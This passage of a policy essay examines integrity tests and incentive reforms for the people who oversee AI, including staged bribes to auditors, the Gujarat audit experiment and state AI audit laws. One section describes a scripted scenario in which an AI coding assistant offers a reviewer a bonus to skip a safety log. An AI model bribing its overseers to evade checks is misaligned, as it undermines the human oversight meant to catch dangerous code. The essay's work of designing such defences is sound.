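5. The testers score the result only after her deadline for reporting, two working days after she opened the message, has also passed.

An auditor passes if she leaves the finding unchanged and reports the recruiter's message by the deadline. She does not have to reply to the recruiter. The testers wait until the deadline to score her because she may feign interest to collect evidence before reporting.

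The first message includes the improper condition, to avoid raising false hopes and to make clear what she would be accepting. It doesn't name the client, because naming the audited company would falsely accuse it of bribery in front of its own auditor. Recruiters often withhold a client's name, so the omission should not reveal that the offer is a test.

A 20% pay rise is an ordinary temptation for someone whose skills are in demand, which helps keep the test from becoming entrapment. But passing the test doesn't show how she would respond to $5 million.

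Email also avoids two weaknesses of New York's random police tests in 1996. Officers did not seem to notice the bait in 15 of 40 tests that reviewers examined, according to figures cited by DCAF, and testers managed to test an officer alone in only 18% of random tests, compared with 67% of targeted ones. With email, testers may be able to check whether an auditor opened the message, and she reads it alone.

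Her report would normally lead the security office to warn all the staff about the crooked recruiter, which would spoil the test for everyone else. One duty officer therefore has to know about the test and hold back the warning. That officer should treat any report that does not match the written plan as a real approach.

### An AI assistant's offer to a code reviewer

The second design tests a reviewer at an AI company who approves code written by an AI assistant. Before approving a change, she must read a log of the network connections the new code makes, which takes about an hour.

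The testers build a dummy copy of an internal tool, with no connection to the company's real products. They put a change to it in her normal queue and write the assistant's messages themselves. In one message, the assistant offers to nominate her for a $200 staff bonus if she marks the log as read without opening it. If she declines, the testers do not repeat the offer.

The testers should write the messages in advance and have a simple program send them. A person typing live would be far too slow to pass for an AI system. A real model could reply quickly, but it might improvise, for example by adding a threat. The company would also have to instruct its own model to bribe its staff. The company should keep the test's transcripts out of the training data for later models.

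The correct response is to read the log, decline the bonus and report the offer as a safety incident. Reporting matters even more here than in the auditor's case, because hundreds of colleagues may use the same model and a genuine offer would be strong evidence that something was wrong with it. A reviewer may instead assume that the assistant has malfunctioned and carry on without reporting the offer. If many reviewers did that, the company would learn that its staff do not know such offers are worth reporting.

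Some reviewers skip the log because they are busy, even without the offer of a bonus, so a skipped check does not prove that the offer caused it. The testers need a comparison group that reviews the same change and receives no offer. If 3 of 20 reviewers skip the log without an offer and 4 of 20 skip it with one, there is little reason to think the bonus made a difference, and the company's main problem is carelessness.

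Subjects are more likely to recognize this test than the first design, because people at AI companies build staged situations to test their models and a coding assistant that offers money would be surprising. The test would be more convincing at a company whose agents already spend money or issue rewards as part of their work.

The safeguards also differ. If a reviewer reports the offer, the security team may shut down a real model, so a duty officer must be able to confirm within minutes that the offer was staged. The testers should never stage an offer during a live safety alert, because a reviewer who stopped to deal with the offer might leave a real danger unattended.

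### Scores, debriefing and consequences

| Score | Auditor | Code reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | Keeps the finding and reports the offer in time | Reads the log and reports the offer in time |
| Refused only | Keeps the finding but does not report | Reads the log but does not report |
| Procedural failure | Keeps the finding but breaks another rule, such as sending the recruiter confidential details | Skips the log without taking the bonus |
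| Accepted | Agrees to change the finding and does not report | Agrees to the bonus, skips the log and does not report |
| No result | Never opens the message, or recognises the test | Never reads the offer, or recognises the test |

A few cases will not fit the table. An auditor might soften the finding without answering the recruiter, perhaps because a colleague persuaded her that the wording was too harsh. The panel should ask for her reasons before it scores her.

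The panel should also judge the testers. According to DCAF, New York investigators fill in a result sheet after each test, and a supervisor can use it to criticise both the officer and the testing team. If a tester departs from the script or applies pressure after a refusal, the panel should cancel the result.

The testers should then debrief every participant in person, including those who passed. They would explain what they had staged and why, show each person the record and give her a chance to dispute the score. They would also ask whether she had suspected a test, although a message she wrote to a colleague at the time is better evidence of suspicion than her memory. Because debriefing reveals the scenario, the organisation could run all its tests within the same fortnight, debrief everyone together and then retire the scenario.

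Staff should know the possible consequences before any test begins. Those who report an offer deserve thanks. Those who refuse it but don't report it need a short conversation about how to report, and nothing should go on their file. A procedural failure would usually lead to training, although leaking confidential details could justify discipline under the ordinary rules.

Accepting an offer is more serious. The organisation should take the person off final decisions and have a colleague recheck her recent work while the panel hears her side. She should see all the evidence and be able to appeal, protections that the Moldovan inspector Ivan Cavca did not have in full. Dismissal might be reasonable for an auditor who agreed to falsify a finding, while a warning might be enough for a reviewer who took $200 to skip one log.

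None of this is possible if the organisation keeps the results anonymous, though anonymity probably encourages honest debriefing. DCAF recommends a pilot before any expensive programme. An anonymous pilot would be a sensible start because nobody yet knows whether these scenarios work.

### What a small group can show

Suppose 20 auditors take the test and none accepts the offer. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 15% on the acceptance rate, and the exact calculation gives 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. If one of the 20 accepted, the bound would rise to about 22%.

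For example, if 12 of an institute's 100 evaluators would accept the offer, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 6% of the time. So even if all 20 people tested refuse the offer, 12 of the 100 could still be willing to accept it.

Getting the upper bound on the failure rate below 1% takes 299 tests without a failure. The table also shows the results for a test that catches only 30% of the people who would take a real offer of this kind, perhaps because the others are suspicious of strangers.

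| Clean tests | Upper bound if the test catches everyone | Upper bound if it catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | No limit |
| 20 | 14% | 46% |
| 59 | 5% | 17% |
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 299 | 1% | 3% |

Tests with no result don't count towards these totals. If people missed the offer as often as New York's officers seemed to miss the bait, an organisation would need to run about 480 tests to get 299 usable ones. Few groups of AI overseers are large enough for that. Testing 100 people three times would not be equivalent to testing 300 people once, because someone who refuses the first offer will probably refuse a similar one next year, and will also know more about the tests.

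### Screening people or measuring reports

An employer could use these tests to screen individuals, but passing once is very weak evidence that a person is incorruptible. If 2% of evaluators are corruptible and the test catches 30% of them, an evaluator who passes still has a 1.4% chance of being corruptible.

A team's reporting rate is much easier to measure than its acceptance rate, because reports should be common and acceptances rare. If 12 of 20 people report the offer, the best estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 78%, which is imprecise but still useful. Suppose 8 of 20 people report at first, and 17 of a different 20 report after the institute sets up a simple reporting button. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the institute would have good evidence that reporting had improved, though it could not be sure that the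 button was the reason.

Reports also protect colleagues. If a briber approaches three people and each has an independent 60% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is 94%. If each has a 20% chance, it is 49%. The chance is lower if the briber knows the team well enough to choose people who are unlikely to report.

Some people will report an offer only because they suspect a test, but their reports would still be valuable if the offer were real. A manager who wants a good score could also tip off the team, so the institute should not tie anyone's bonus to the reporting rate.

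For most groups of AI overseers, measuring the reporting rate is better than testing individuals. This doesn't require a list of names, and a low rate suggests a remedy the institute can try immediately. Testing individuals makes more sense when there is evidence against a particular person, but an outside investigator should probably take over at that point.

### Who should run the tests?

The employer knows the work best and can build a convincing dummy system. An AI company could run the reviewer test fairly easily, because it would be offering its own money to its own employee. The auditor test is legally riskier because offering a reward for a false finding may be a crime, which is presumably why Moldova's law stated that testers committed no offence. A private firm can't exempt itself in this way, so it would need legal advice and perhaps the cooperation of the police.

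An AI company should never test the outside evaluators and auditors who check it. A staged bribe from the company would look exactly like a real one, so a company caught offering a real bribe could claim it was running a test. To rule out this excuse, testers should file every test plan with an outside body before sending the first message. Everyone could then treat any offer without a plan on file as genuine.

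A government could give testers clear legal powers and make tests a condition of an audit firm's licence. In Europe, it would first have to prove a risk of corruption in the group being tested, as the Cavca judgment requires for random tests. But a government is not always neutral, since it may want a national AI company to succeed or be one of its large customers. Its own evaluators might also suspect that a test was punishment for an inconvenient report. A public tester should therefore be separate from both the ministry that promotes the industry and the institute whose staff it tests.

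An independent body that covers many organisations would be more credible and would ease the problem of small numbers. If 15 organisations each provided 20 usable tests, 300 results with no acceptances would put the average acceptance rate below about 1%, though the rate at one organisation could still be much higher. The body would need technical staff and access to sensitive workplaces. If AI companies paid for it, they should not be able to cut its budget after an embarrassing result.

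Dividing the work is probably the most practical arrangement. The independent body would keep the register, draw the names, approve the plans and hear appeals, while the employer would supply the technical setting. This is slower than letting a company's security team run everything, but it prevents the people who build the tests from choosing who is tested.

### Misuse against critical staff

DCAF notes that researchers have warned that police could use integrity tests to discredit rivals inside the force. An AI company could do the same to a safety researcher who criticizes it by letting colleagues know that she was "under investigation", which would damage her even if she passed every test.

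A company could also abuse the tests more subtly, by testing loyalty to itself and calling it integrity. For example, a tester might pose as a journalist or a regulator and ask an engineer whether the company has hidden a safety problem. The company would learn who was willing to talk, and other staff would learn to distrust real journalists and regulators. Testers should therefore never pose as anyone to whom staff might legitimately report wrongdoing, including lawyers and union representatives. RAND lists whistleblower protection among its measures for the second of its five levels, well below the level at which its earlier report suggests integrity tests. A company should therefore have that protection in place before it runs the tests.

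Choosing whom to test by lottery makes it harder to single people out, as long as the company does not run the lottery. The independent body should also limit how often anyone can be tested, and require separate approval before testing someone who has recently raised a concern.

Outsiders could then check the results for signs of abuse. Suppose 10 of a company's 200 safety staff have formally objected to a decision, and the company tests 20 people that year. A fair lottery would select one objector on average, and the chance of it selecting five or more would be about one in 900. If five were selected, the company would have to explain why. The independent body could publish this comparison every year without naming anyone.

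### Testing executives

The people who decide whether to release a model should be chosen for testing at random on the same terms as everyone else, if only because junior staff would reasonably resent a programme that exempted their bosses. An outside body would have to run their tests, since a security team can't easily trick the executives who control its budget. The board could know in advance how many tests there will be, but not the dates or scenarios.

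Testing them would still provide little evidence. If a company has six such executives and all of them pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is 39%. A chief executive is also unlikely to believe a stranger who offers a job in return for a decision.

In Moldova, a candidate for chief of the police inspectorate must pass an integrity test before being appointed, according to DCAF. A board could do the same before it appoints someone with power over releases, but a candidate who knows about the requirement will be on guard throughout the application period.

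It may be more useful to test the staff who work under the executives. In an announced exercise, an executive could pretend to order an evaluator to delete a finding, and the evaluator would have to show how she would report it. RAND's level 4 calls for a route outside the company, such as the FBI, when staff suspect that a senior official is involved in illegitimate access to model weights. The exercise would quickly show whether evaluators have a similar route for a suppressed finding and know how to use it.

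For many executives, the strongest inducement is legal and involves no briber. A chief executive whose shares would rise by $50 million when a model goes on sale, for example, already has a reason to approve it. Testers can't stage this offer because the company has already made it.

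## Would changing the overseers' incentives work better?

An integrity test leaves an overseer's incentives as they are and adds one staged temptation. A regulator could instead change who chooses her, who pays her and who rechecks her work. For outside auditors, such changes would probably do more good than testing. In a large experiment in India, audit firms reported much more honestly when the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them. There is less evidence that similar changes would protect other overseers, or anyone facing blackmail.

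### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant originally hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported. Auditors who reported honestly also risked losing the client, and a reputation for leniency brought in business.

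In 2009 and 2010 the researchers and the regulator tried a different system in two industrial regions. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants in the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool of research money paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
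3. Engineering colleges carried out unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges checked a sample of plants in both groups. The table compares how many pollution readings the colleges and the auditors each reported as within the legal limit.

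| System | Within the limit, colleges | Within the limit, auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| New | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The new system therefore eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in 2010. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system.

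This comparison is a problem for any attempt to sort overseers into honest and corrupt ones. A firm might have sent different staff to different plants, but the simpler explanation is that the same auditors were honest under one set of incentives and dishonest under the other. The regulator would have learned little from an integrity test of those auditors unless the test reproduced the incentives of their ordinary work.

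The plants responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by the research centre J-PAL, describes this as a 28% reduction. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate is sensitive to a few very high readings among plants in the old system. It drops to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

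The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator usually kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it risked little from an honest report. A second experiment, which doubled the number of government inspections, also suggests that checking achieves little without a credible penalty. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to their funder, gives preliminary results in which the inspected plants received more citations but did not significantly reduce their pollution.

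Gujarat's regulator approved the main changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price.

### How much did the back-checks matter?

The experiment can't show which of the four changes made auditors more honest, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. Without back-checks, a plant could secretly top up the auditor's fixed fee in return for a good report. Without random assignment, an auditor who hoped for repeat business would still benefit from seeming lenient.

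Reported pollution in the new system jumped at the start of 2010, when pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants in the old system if the colleges had recently back-checked one of their clients. These patterns suggest that accuracy pay and back-checks each helped, but neither comparison was randomised.

Even if the back-checks caused most of the improvement, this would not be evidence for integrity tests. A back-check repeats real work and compares the results, without a false identity or a staged offer, and the auditors knew that it might happen. It can expose a false reading, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a bribe, laziness or a broken instrument. An integrity test shows how someone responds to an improper offer, but not whether their ordinary work is accurate.

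Duflo and colleagues mention a method between the two, a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI institute could do this by planting a known flaw in a model and seeing whether the evaluator reports it. Duflo and colleagues thought back-checks were a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies anyway. Planted flaws might be more useful when dangers are rare, because an evaluator who always reports "no problem found" would usually be right.

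Rerunning an AI evaluator's experiments would be the closest equivalent to a back-check. Suppose that an institute reruns the experiments behind 20% of its findings, that a rerun always exposes a false finding, and that an evaluator caught falsifying one returns the bribe and loses a career worth $200,000 to her. By the same reasoning as for integrity tests, she would gain on average from any bribe above $50,000. An institute that reran the experiments behind every important finding could deter much larger bribes, unless the briber also bribed the person doing the reruns.

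However, many AI findings are harder to check than the pollution in a pipe. A second evaluator can count how often a model completes a cyberattack, but she may honestly disagree with the first about whether the result is alarming. Paying evaluators to match her judgment might encourage them to guess it instead of forming their own. The company would also have to keep the same version of the model available for the second evaluation.

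### Second approvers and rotation

Bribery is harder when two people must agree to what the briber wants, instead of one. In the hypothetical institute where 30 of 100 evaluators would accept $5 million, an evaluator chosen at random would accept 30% of the time, but both members of a random pair would accept only about 9% of the time. Requiring two people also helps against blackmail, because the blackmailer needs a damaging secret about each of them. It protects less against persuasion, since the same argument may convince both.

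The approval rule should depend on the decision. Two people should have to approve a risky command, so that either can stop it. But if two people have to approve a warning before the institute publishes it, a briber can block it by corrupting only one of them. The institute should instead keep a warning in the report unless both people agree to remove it.

Adding people is not enough if they share the same incentives. In Gujarat's old system, each audit team had four technically qualified members, but the teams still produced false reports on a large scale. All four worked for a firm that wanted to keep the client. The engineering colleges were a better second check because they never audited these plants for a fee. Similarly, an AI company would gain more from a second approver whose bonus does not depend on the release date.

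The European Union's AI Act applies a rule of this kind only to high-risk systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Generally, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Rotation makes it harder for a company to build a relationship with one overseer through years of small favours, and a successor may discover what the previous auditor hid. But Gujarat's old system limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same plant, and this did not prevent the false reports. Each new firm still depended on the plant for its fee and hoped for more work.

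Rotation would probably work better if someone other than the company chose each new auditor. Even then, an AI auditor may need months to understand a company's models, records and safety rules, and frequent rotation would waste much of that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of time or money.

### Jobs, disclosure and safe ways to report

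A limit on later employment would weaken job offers, perhaps the most natural thing to offer an evaluator with rare skills. If she can't join an AI company for a year after leaving her institute, a company's promise of a job is worth less to her. The promise is also less reliable, because she could hardly sue the company for breaking an illegal promise. The company could still offer her cash or hire her husband.

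Such a limit would also make it harder to hire evaluators. People who know how to test dangerous models have few possible employers, and some would refuse to work at an institute that kept them from moving to most of the others. The institute could pay departing evaluators during the waiting period, but it would then have less money for evaluations. The Gujarat experiment did not test employment limits, so it doesn't show whether their benefits would outweigh these drawbacks.

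Disclosure is cheaper, and with it the public would have known from the start that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. It also means nobody can blackmail an evaluator over shares she has already declared. But it does little to prevent bribery, because neither side will disclose a bribe.

A conflict of interest can keep distorting reports even when everyone knows about it. In Gujarat, plants openly paid their auditors, and the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. The regulator responded mainly by giving the audits little attention. Disclosure therefore protects readers from believing biased reports, but it may not remove the bias.

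Protected reporting channels are the most useful of these measures against threats. An engineer who fears dismissal for objecting to a release needs a law that forbids retaliation and someone outside the company to contact. The institute could promise an evaluator facing blackmail over an affair that it will not discipline her for the affair if she reports the threat. She would still risk exposure, but not losing her job. However, the existence of a channel does not show that people will use it.

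### What AI laws require

Illinois is the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies that train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risks.

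| Law | Yearly independent audit of developers | Who selects and pays | Protection for staff who report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | The developer | Ban on retaliation, anonymous internal channel, state hotline |
| California SB 53 | No | No required auditor | Right to sue over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No required auditor | None in the Act |
| EU AI Act | No, but outside assessment of some high-risk systems | Usually the provider | EU whistleblower rules |

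In Illinois, independence mainly means that neither the developer nor the auditor has a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor's payment doesn't depend on the audit's results. These rules forbid some obvious abuses, such as a bonus for a favourable report or an audit by a firm that owns the developer's shares. The auditor must also describe any conflicts of interest among the people involved.

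However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system. The developer can't make this year's fee depend on the result, but the Act doesn't stop it from hiring a more lenient firm next year. The Act also doesn't require back-checks, a waiting period before an auditor can take a job with the developer, or rotation. Even the old Gujarat rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years with a plant.

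Illinois may get better results because a developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit, which lets outside experts look for mistakes. A well-known auditor also has a reputation to lose. But Duflo and colleagues point out that in the United States, even markets with a few large, well-known firms have not produced reliably accurate reporting without oversight by a regulator.

Penalties may also be too small to make an honest audit matter. The version of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed caps the fine at $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to follow the company's own safety framework. That is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to need an audit, though bad publicity could cost the company much more.

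California and New York do not require independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both make large developers describe how they use outside parties to assess risks, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this "a self-described policy commitment". A developer can therefore choose its own evaluator and set the terms. New York's original law included a yearly audit, but lawmakers removed it when they brought the law closer to California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

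The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced in July, would bring audits back. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited auditors. The state could also bar an auditor's employees from joining an AI developer for some time after they leave the auditor. That restriction would address the job offer directly, but each developer would still choose its auditor from the accredited list and pay for the audit.

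Under the EU AI Act, providers assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as ranking job applicants. Certain biometric systems may need an independent outside assessor, but the provider can generally choose which one. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them but do not need a yearly outside audit. The European Commission can evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts, which is closer to the Gujarat reform because the company does not choose the evaluator.

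The states could adopt more of that reform without spending public money. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, and Illinois has a similar charge. A state could collect audit fees in the same way, pay auditors a fixed rate and assign them by lottery. Few organisations can audit a leading AI company, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. If only three auditors were qualified, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite, but it still could not dismiss an auditor who reported a violation.

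The laws' protections for people who report problems also differ. Illinois bans retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously and must update them every month. The Senate's version requires the company to share each quarter's reports with its officers and directors, except any the report accuses. In California, equivalent employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

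These rules seem to be written mainly for the developers' own employees, so an outside auditor whose manager tells her to soften a finding might not be covered. Protection also depends on what is reported. Secretly paying for a favourable audit would violate the Illinois Act, so an employee who reported it should be protected. But an AI assistant's offer of $200 to skip one log might not count as a violation or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. An employer that wants to hear about such offers would have to write broader rules of its own.

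### Should an institute do both?

The best argument for also using integrity tests is that structural measures can leave attempted bribery undetected. Suppose a recruiter offers an evaluator a job in return for dropping a finding, and she refuses but tells nobody. A rerun confirms her result, the second approver signs off on the finding, and the institute never learns about the offer. The recruiter can then approach one of her colleagues. The institute can't calculate what share of real offers its staff report, because it doesn't know how many they receive, but it knows how many staged offers it made and can calculate the share of those that staff report.

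Tests might also deter some bribes that occasional back-checks would not. If evaluators receive ten staged offers for every real one, the largest bribe deterred would be $2 million, compared with $50,000 for a 20% back-check under the same calculation. But the testers would sometimes have to offer similar amounts, which would bring back the problem of entrapment.

The money for testing could instead pay for more direct protection. If a small programme took one person's working year, or about 1,800 hours, that person could use the same time to rerun 45 findings at 40 hours each. The reruns would catch honest mistakes as well as corrupt reports, and they would be useful even if nobody offered a bribe. They would also strain staff trust less than secret tests. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300,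 mainly from lower pollution. There is no comparable estimate for integrity tests.

This is a good reason to introduce reruns, independent assignment and a protected reporting channel first. The channel should come before any test, because a low reporting rate is hard to interpret if staff have nowhere safe to report. Once these measures are in place, a small anonymous test could show whether staff use the channel when they are busy, which a cheaper, announced exercise could not.

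Company executives need a different solution, because the Illinois ban on financial interests does not stop them from owning the company's shares. A board could require a second approval from someone without shares, or make executives wait several years before selling theirs. A longer wait would give them more reason to care whether the model causes harm after its release, though they would still profit if it caused none.
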